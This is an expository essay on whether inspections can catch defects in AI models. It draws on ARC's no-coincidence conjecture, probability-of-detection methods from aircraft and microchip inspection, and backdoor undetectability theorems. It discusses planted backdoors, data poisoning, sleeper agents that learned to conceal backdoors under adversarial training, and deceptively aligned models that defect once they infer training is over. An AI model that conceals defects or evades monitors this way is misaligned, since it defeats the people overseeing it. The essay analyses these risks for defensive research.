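This belief extends mathematician Timothy Gowers's informal principle that outrageous coincidences in mathematics happen for a reason. If 11% of the digits of π were 3s, mathematicians would expect to find an explanation. In 2025 the Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* proposed a precise version for reversible circuits, which never send two different inputs to the same output.

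Take a circuit C that turns 3n bits into 3n bits. Let P(C) be the property that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros. If the circuit behaves like a random shuffle, each has a chance of about 2⁻ⁿ of producing such an output, so the chance that none does is roughly

(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ).

For n = 10, about a million inputs each have a 1 in 1,024 chance of a hit, so we would expect about a thousand hits. The chance of no hits is around 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵. Yet some circuits have the property. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns final zeros into ones, which explains why it has no hits.

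The conjecture states that a polynomial-time verifier V exists, which receives a circuit C and a string of advice π, such that:

- for every circuit with property P, some π of polynomial length makes V accept;
- for 99% of random circuits, no π makes V accept.

The advice serves as the explanation. It only has to point out something unusual enough to make P(C) believable, not prove that P(C) is true. Suppose a circuit leaves the first n bits of its input unchanged and scrambles the rest. By the same kind of estimate, it has about a 37% chance of having property P. V must accept every such circuit that has the property. Pointing out the unchanged bits should be enough, though V will then also accept some circuits that lack the property.

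If the conjecture said 100% instead of 99%, it would be equivalent to NP = coNP. That would mean that whenever no input makes a circuit do some particular thing, there is a short, easily checked proof of this. Most complexity theorists think that is false, and so does ARC. ARC hopes that spotting unusual structure is much easier than proving a property outright.

### Status and objections

Nobody has proved or refuted the conjecture. ARC formulated it in 2023 and says it hasn't worked on the conjecture directly for some time. ARC suspects that even if the conjecture is true, the standard axioms of mathematics can't prove it, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has property P by chance. In the discussion under *A computational no-coincidence principle*, its author acknowledges that many theoretical computer scientists think the conjecture is false. *Amplifying the Computational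 No-Coincidence Conjecture* shows that, given a plausible extra assumption, the conjecture implies arbitrarily stronger versions of itself. Refuting any of those versions would therefore show that either the conjecture or the assumption is false.

The conjecture has also been hard to state correctly. An early version asked about circuits that output 1 on every input, but a verifier could succeed by trying a few random inputs, without any explanation. A version about counting triangles in networks of points turned out to be true for uninteresting reasons. ARC accepts that the current version might have a similar flaw. ARC says it might lose faith that neural networks are explainable, and change direction, if the current version failed for a deeper reason.

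The conjecture is also too weak for ARC's plan. If it is true, a short explanation exists, but people may still be unable to find it. The plan relies on the training record for finding it, and no theorem guarantees that the record will contain it.

*Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, by a former ARC researcher, calls the principle dubious even for mathematics, but its larger concern is facts that come from outside the model. A language model continues "Barack" with "Obama" because of events in the world, and nothing in the weights explains those events. An explanation of the model therefore has to take some facts as given. The critic asks what would stop the explanation from also taking as given that the model behaves well whenever asked, which would leave any deception unexamined.

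An ARC researcher replied in 2026 that the organisation now takes only facts about the data as given, prefers simple ones such as "Obama follows Barack", and wants to use them to explain everything the network computes. The claim "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself, so the method should look for simpler facts that explain it. This position is clearer than ARC's earlier one, but ARC hasn't yet tested it on a trained language model.

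The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has recently made progress on a narrower goal. *Competing with sampling* describes this goal as outperforming random sampling at understanding a network's outputs. For simple networks, ARC has an algorithm that estimates the average output from the weights more efficiently than running the network on random inputs. The algorithm works on average over randomly chosen weights, but trained weights aren't random. Estimates for trained networks would therefore need advice from the training record, and ARC acknowledges in its overview that it doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial example of that. The former researcher had the impression that ARC's staff usually gave their ambitious plans a 10–20% chance of success.

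### What a perfect record leaves open

Even if the bank had a jointly generated random seed, a complete copy of the data and an exact replay of the training run, any poisoned training examples would have the same effect in the replay as in the original run. Snoogle might not know about them, because a stranger could have put them on a website from which Snoogle collected text.

The training record lets the bank search the data, which an inspector with only the weights can't do. But if 100 of a billion documents are poisoned, a random sample of a million has only about a 10% chance of including one, and someone reading it might not recognise it as poisoned. ARC's plan could miss poisoned documents for the same reason. It relies on samples to learn about the data, on the grounds that nature, unlike the model, hasn't been optimised to fool anyone, though the overview names data poisoning as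 the exception.

The record also can't show that the agreed procedure was a good one. *OPEN-1B* claims only to let an auditor establish exactly how a model was trained, not to remove the model's biases. If the bank ordered a random-features classifier and certified every random number, the classifier would have no planted direction, but a few random steps could still flip its decisions. Such an audit would also miss deceptive alignment, which would arise from ordinary training and leave nothing false in the record.

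## Accidental and deliberate defects

Deceptive alignment would arise without anyone planning it, whereas Snoogle designs its backdoor to escape inspection. How much confidence a clean inspection should give therefore depends partly on how a defect would have arisen. Aircraft engineers have a well-developed method for measuring how often their inspections miss cracks, but it works only for defects that nobody is trying to hide.

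### How engineers measure what an inspection misses

Inspectors use non-destructive testing to look for flaws in a part without damaging it, for example with ultrasound or with a fluorescent dye that seeps into cracks. The US Department of Defense handbook MIL-HDBK-1823A, *Nondestructive Evaluation System Reliability Assessment* (2009), explains how to measure how well such methods work on engines and airframes. Engineers give inspectors specimens with cracks of known size and record which cracks the inspectors find. From the results, the engineers estimate a probability-of-detection curve, POD(a), which gives the expected fraction of cracks of size a that the inspection will find.

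If the inspection reports only hits and misses, engineers can fit a curve of the form

ln( POD(a) / (1 − POD(a)) ) = β₀ + β₁ · a.

Suppose the best fit has β₀ = −3 and β₁ = 2, with crack size a in millimetres. The inspection then finds 27% of 1 mm cracks, half of 1.5 mm cracks and 95% of 3 mm cracks. It finds 90% of cracks at about 2.6 mm, a size called a90. Because the specimens are only a sample, engineers also calculate a more cautious figure, a90/95, using a method that would give a value above the true a90 in 95% of similar experiments. Designers commonly use a90/95 as the crack size they can rely on an inspection to find.

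According to the handbook, the aim is to determine the largest crack the system can miss, not the smallest it can find. It therefore warns against tests that make the system look better than it is. For inspections that record only whether a crack was found, it recommends at least 60 cracked sites and at least three times as many sound ones. The inspectors should be a random selection of those who will do the work, not the best ones, and they shouldn't become familiar with the specimens. The cracks should form as they would in service, or the test may be "unnecessarily difficult or uselessly easy".

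Tests of model inspections don't yet meet this standard. For example, the test of Microsoft's scanner used 13 clean models and 41 with one kind of backdoor, roughly the reverse of the recommended proportion. More fundamentally, nobody has an equivalent of crack size for models. The handbook requires a size that engineers can measure, and flaws of the same size should produce similar signals. Possible measures include the length of a trigger and the number of poisoned examples, but in the TrojAI experiments both mattered less than where the bad response appeared in the training text.

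The method also assumes that cracks don't depend on how they are inspected, which is a safe assumption for metal. An airline that switches from dye to ultrasound may find different cracks, but the switch doesn't affect which cracks form. Engineers can therefore measure the curve on specimens and apply it to parts in service.

### Three inspections that each find 90%

Suppose an airline uses three methods that each find 90% of flaws, independently of one another. Together they miss 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 of flaws, or 0.1%.

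This result depends on the methods missing flaws independently of one another, as well as on each finding 90%. If 10% of flaws lie at an angle at which no method can detect them, and every method finds the rest, each method finds 90% but all of them together still miss 10%. The Department of Defense warns against the similar mistake of believing that engineers can improve detection by repeating the same inspection.

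If one possible flaw in a thousand escapes all three methods, a saboteur who knows the methods can make that flaw every time. The airline will then find none of his flaws, even though it still finds 99.9% of accidental ones.

To state the difference formally, let m(I, f) be the chance that inspection I misses flaw f, let μ be the population of flaws that arise by accident, and let S be the set of flaws that the saboteur is able to make. The miss rates are then:

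- **accidental flaws:** the average of m(I, f) over flaws f drawn from μ;
- **deliberate flaws:** the maximum of m(I, f) over flaws f in S.

The average and maximum miss rates can both be 0.1% if every miss is due to random noise in the instruments. Every flaw then has the same small chance of escaping, and a saboteur gains nothing by choosing which flaw to plant. But if one flaw in a thousand always escapes and the others never do, the average is 0.1% and the maximum is 100%. A measured detection rate doesn't distinguish these cases.

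The population μ stays the same when the airline changes its inspection, so the airline can estimate the average by testing. But the saboteur can choose a new flaw after each change. Keeping the inspection secret may help. If every flaw he can make gets past at most two of the three methods, an airline that picks a method at random after he has chosen his flaw has at least a one-in-three chance of catching him. Picking at random doesn't help if some flaw gets past all three. The theorems on white-box undetectable backdoors describe an even worse case, a defect that escapes every efficient inspection.

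In the runtime game of Christiano and colleagues, a single detection method has to work for every distribution of inputs, every original function and every valid backdoored function, even though the attacker knows the method. But its success rate is averaged over randomly drawn triggers.

### Finding changes in a microchip

Chips can contain deliberate physical defects. Many companies design chips but pay another firm to make them, and that firm could add a hardware Trojan, a malicious change to the circuit. In *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), Puschner, Moos and colleagues tested whether inspectors could find such changes by comparing the finished chip with its design file.

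The red team couldn't alter existing chips, so it made ten changes to the design files for each of four chips, which had 3.4 million cells in total. A cell is a small standard circuit, such as a logic gate. Some changes replaced filler with a working cell, and others replaced one working cell with another. The blue team removed silicon from the back of each chip, photographed the lowest layer with an electron microscope and compared the cells with the design files. It didn't know what had been changed or where.

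| Chip generation | Changes found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 90 nanometres | 10 of 10 | 136 |
| 65 nanometres | 10 of 10 | 6 |
| 40 nanometres | 10 of 10 | 15 |
| 28 nanometres | 7 of 10 | 360 |

The blue team found 37 of the 40 changes and raised 517 false alarms, about 14 for every change it found. That is manageable if a person can check a few hundred suspicious cells by eye. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* attributes the three misses partly to image quality, since on the smallest chip one speck of dust can hide a whole row of cells. Puschner thought the results justified "cautious optimism".

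The design file made this possible. The blue team could treat any difference from the design as suspicious, without needing to know what a Trojan looks like. A saboteur who has to add or replace cells creates a difference whichever cells he chooses.

The red team, however, put its changes at random positions. The result is an average detection rate, so it is weaker evidence about a saboteur who picks the cells that are hardest to recognise. *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* describes a contest in which the attackers did adapt. Four teams with 23 designers tried to remove the weaknesses in chip layouts before manufacture, while three experts kept inventing new ways to insert Trojans. Even the highly optimised layouts had some exploitable weaknesses. This contest tested prevention rather than detection, so it doesn't contradict the figure of 37 in 40.

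Puschner and colleagues also assumed that the design itself contained no Trojan. If the designer had included one, the chip would still have matched its design file.

A bank inspecting Snoogle's classifier has no design file to compare it with. Repeating the training exactly would provide a reference, but Snoogle both designs and makes the classifier, so the reference might contain the backdoor too.

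### Accidental defects in models

A hidden defect in a model can arise by accident, through a training process that happens to favour concealment, or because a person or the model itself intended it.

Accidental defects that behave like backdoors are common. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) looked for natural counterparts to known types of planted backdoor in models that developers had trained normally on clean data. It found 315 in 56 models, including image classifiers in which a small patch changes the answer. Scanners designed for planted backdoors found at most 65 of them.

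*EX-RAY* (2021) reports that up to 40% of the 552 clean models in one round of the TrojAI competition had natural backdoors that were very hard to distinguish from planted ones. As a result, the competitors' scanners raised many false alarms. The triggers for natural backdoors often contain strong features of the class they make the model predict. One showed the eyes and beak of a junco, a small bird.

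Detection rates measured on test defects apply to accidental defects if the two are similar. The result of 65 out of 315 shows how badly the rates can mislead when the two differ. The theorems on undetectable backdoors do not apply to accidental defects, because nobody used a secret to construct the weights. Average-case methods, such as the Alignment Research Center's algorithm for estimating a simple network's average output, are also more reasonable for accidental defects than for deliberate ones, because no saboteur chose the weights.

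Someone can still deliberately exploit an accidental defect. If ordinary customers trigger it by chance, the average over their inputs describes the risk. But if a fraudster searches for inputs that trigger it, the bank faces the worst case, and monitors and forecasts tested on ordinary inputs may fail.

Accidental defects can also be much broader than a patch on an image. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) cites a finding by Betley and colleagues that training a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, can make it misbehave in unrelated areas.

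An inspector may not be able to tell whether a defect was an accident. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, show that without some assumption about the structure of the training data, nobody can distinguish a planted backdoor from a naturally occurring feature. Suppose every photograph with a tennis ball has the label "dog". The photographs alone don't reveal whether dog owners or a saboteur put the balls there. Khaddaj and colleagues therefore assume that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the data, and they use this assumption to derive a detection algorithm with a guarantee. A saboteur who knew about the algorithm might plant a weaker feature instead.

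Whether a defect was accidental or deliberate may not matter much once the bank has found it, because the bank should refuse the model either way. It matters more when the bank has found nothing and wants to know how likely it is to have missed a defect.

### Concealment that training favours

Defects can come to depend on the inspection without anyone intending it. Suppose an ultrasound method always finds 90% of cracks and never finds the other 10%. If an airline repairs every crack it finds, the only cracks left will be ones the method can't detect. The 90% detection rate won't apply to them, even though the cracks themselves haven't changed.

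Training can change defects as well as remove some of them. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) describes how Hubinger and colleagues tried in 2024 to remove backdoors they had deliberately planted in Anthropic's sleeper agents. They used supervised training, reinforcement learning from human feedback and adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs that provoke bad behaviour. The backdoors persisted, and adversarial training inadvertently taught the models to conceal them better.

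*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* treats this as a lower bound on how hard it is to remove deception that arises by itself, since these researchers knew what they were trying to remove. That doesn't follow, because a backdoor with a sharply defined trigger may be harder to train away than a habit that also shows up on ordinary inputs, where training can correct it.

The sleeper agents had also become better at hiding from the behavioural tests used in training. That training did not use activation probes, so it did not reward the models for hiding from them, and Anthropic's simple probes worked very well on sleeper agents. In general, training favours concealment only from checks whose results influence it and from similar checks.

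The experiments on training against monitors are therefore the most relevant evidence for this origin. They include Gupta and Jenner's work, in which some kinds of monitor failed and others kept working.

The resulting miss rate is between the average and the maximum. Training selects for weights that pass the monitor, as a saboteur would, but only from those that gradient descent can reach. The cryptographic theorems cover attackers who can use any efficient method, including choosing a secret first and building the weights to fit it, so they don't show that training would produce a defect that well hidden.

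### A defect that a person intends

The worst-case theorems assume someone who controls the whole model and wants to deceive the inspector. Besides the backdoor results, they include the work of Moitra, Mossel and Sandon. *Spoofing Generalization* (2021) shows that a malicious maker can build a model that fits its training data perfectly but is practically useless on new data. No efficient observer can distinguish it from a perfect model, even with the complete training set. Goldwasser and colleagues criticised this work because the deceptive models look unlike natural ones.

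The proof assumes indistinguishability obfuscation and a special type of digital signature. It also assumes that observers can recognise a valid input but can't easily produce new ones, which stops them from testing the model on fresh examples. A bank that had withheld some loan records from Snoogle could test the classifier on them and would quickly discover that it was useless. A backdoor is a more serious threat to the bank because it leaves ordinary accuracy intact.

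How far the theorems apply depends on what the attacker controls. Snoogle, which trains the model, can choose the random weights, as the random-features proof requires. An attacker who can only put poisoned text on a website can't choose any weights and may not know how the developer will inspect the model. The theorems don't guarantee him an undetectable backdoor. Experiments on poisoned models are better evidence for his case, though their detection rates may overstate the chance of catching him if he knows which detector the developer will use.

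### Deceptive alignment as a backdoor

The remaining possibility is that the model itself has a reason to hide. Jacob Hilton of ARC traces this worry to current training methods, which are good at improving a model's average behaviour on training inputs but don't guarantee its behaviour in the worst case or on different inputs. A model that could tell when its training was over might cooperate only until then.

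Christiano and colleagues fit this possibility into their game as follows:

- D is the distribution of training inputs;
- f is the fully cooperative model that the developer wanted;
- f* is the deceptively aligned model;
- x* is an input on which f* stops cooperating, because it contains clues that training is over.

Here, ordinary training produces f* in place of the attacker. Treating training as an attacker is a worst-case assumption and doesn't imply any intent to deceive the developer. The assumption is useful because a defence that works against every f* will also work against whichever one training produces.

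It is difficult to decide what the attacker should be allowed to do. Hilton notes that an unconstrained adversary will always win, but that any particular constraint may be unrealistic. A defence that works in theory may then fail in practice because real training does something the constraint forbids.

The game's condition that f and f* rarely disagree does seem realistic. For a network with a billion weights, the relearning defence needs them to disagree on far fewer than one input in a billion. ARC argues that deceptive behaviour would have to be about that rare during training, or training would remove it. If such a network had a billion training examples, a disagreement rate of one in ten million would produce about a hundred disagreements during training, which could be enough to correct the behaviour. At a rate of one in 100 billion, there would be only about a 1% chance of any disagreement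 appearing.

### Would ordinary training hide a mechanism?

Defenders with limited computation lose the game when the models can be arbitrary circuits, but only to an attacker who uses obfuscation and a punctured pseudorandom function. One objection is that gradient descent is very unlikely to produce either of these.

For example, suppose a rule depends on whether an odd number of ones appears in 20 secret positions of a random 100-bit input. A neural network can express this rule, but a guess with 19 positions right and one wrong agrees with it only half the time, no better than chance. Gradient descent relies on small improvements, and here a partly corrected guess is no more accurate than before. Cryptographic functions are designed to rule out such gradual improvement too. Snoogle avoids this problem because it starts with the secret.

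Christiano and colleagues accept that ordinary training is unlikely to produce their construction, but they think it much more plausible that a trained network would be obfuscated in an informal sense. Trained networks are already very hard to understand, even though nobody has tried to scramble them, and researchers are still working on how to reverse-engineer them. So a deceptive mechanism might go unnoticed even if no cryptography hides it.

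This reply is reasonable, but it supports a weaker conclusion than the theorem does. If a network is merely hard to read with present tools, better tools may make it readable.

ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* considers whether a model could reach its outputs through two quite different mechanisms that no efficient method can tell apart. It acknowledges that a contrived example might interest only theorists, but such examples matter to ARC because it wants methods that work in the worst case. A related reply in *All of Joe Benton's Comments + Replies* gives a reason for optimism. Finding an obfuscated circuit should be no easier than finding the explanation that makes it readable, so if gradient descent can find the circuit, it can also find the explanation.

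The idea is that training, unlike Snoogle, has no secret to start from. It finds everything through a search, and a similar search might find the explanation, though nobody has proved this. Gradient descent trains a model using a measure of how good each answer is. A search for an explanation would need a comparable measure for explanations, and researchers don't yet have a reliable one for large networks.

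Others doubt that training would give a model a reason to deceive. Wheaton argues in *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default* that a model would need long-term goals to have such a reason. In pretraining, the model's score for each word is separate from its scores for later words, so it gains nothing by doing worse now to do better later. Gradient descent should push against a slightly longer-term goal, because that goal would compete with the immediate task before it was long-term enough to make deception worthwhile.

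Wheaton's argument is stronger for pretraining than for reinforcement learning on long tasks, which rewards early steps for results that come much later. Some alignment researchers also argue that training tends to produce simple models, and that a deceptive model may be simpler than a cooperative one. Neither side has settled how likely deceptive alignment is, and the backdoor theorems can't settle it because they assume the attacker has already produced f*.

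### A trigger that nobody draws at random

The analogy fails most clearly for the trigger. In the game, x* is chosen at random, but a deceptively aligned model would stop cooperating on inputs it judged to come from outside training. That judgement might depend on careful reasoning about many small clues.

This undermines the relearning defence, because a deceptive model's triggers might all be among the few inputs on which the defence fails. Other ways of replacing a strange function with a more normal one have the same weakness. ARC points out that many of them might favour deception, because reasoning from goals can be a deeper and more general strategy than following a set of specific rules.

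The trigger also differs from Snoogle's in how often it appears. A password known only to Snoogle can remain unused for years, but a model with no accomplice would need a clue that occurs after training, such as news of recent events. Such clues could be almost absent from training and present in most real use, like snow for the car tested on clear roads. The developer would then have many triggered inputs to study, but only after the misbehaviour had begun.

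The impossibility result doesn't transfer directly either, because its proof depends on the original function f being an obfuscated program. In deceptive alignment, f is the cooperative model the developer hoped to get, and nobody obfuscated it. Christiano and colleagues let the attacker choose f only as a worst-case assumption.

They are more hopeful about mechanistic defences, which are based on how a model computes its answer. The part of the model that concludes training is over should be active on the trigger and inactive on most random inputs. A defence that could detect this would not need the trigger to be random. So far, however, their main example is the depth check for decision trees.

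Probes for deception also look for a sign of the model's own intent. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* points out that these probes assume that a deceptive model represents both its real goal and the one it professes, and that the conflict between the two shows in its activations. A model that pursued a harmful goal without seeing a reason to hide it would have no such conflict, so the probes could miss it. Ordinary behavioural tests would have a better chance of catching that model, because it would have no reason to act differently when tested.
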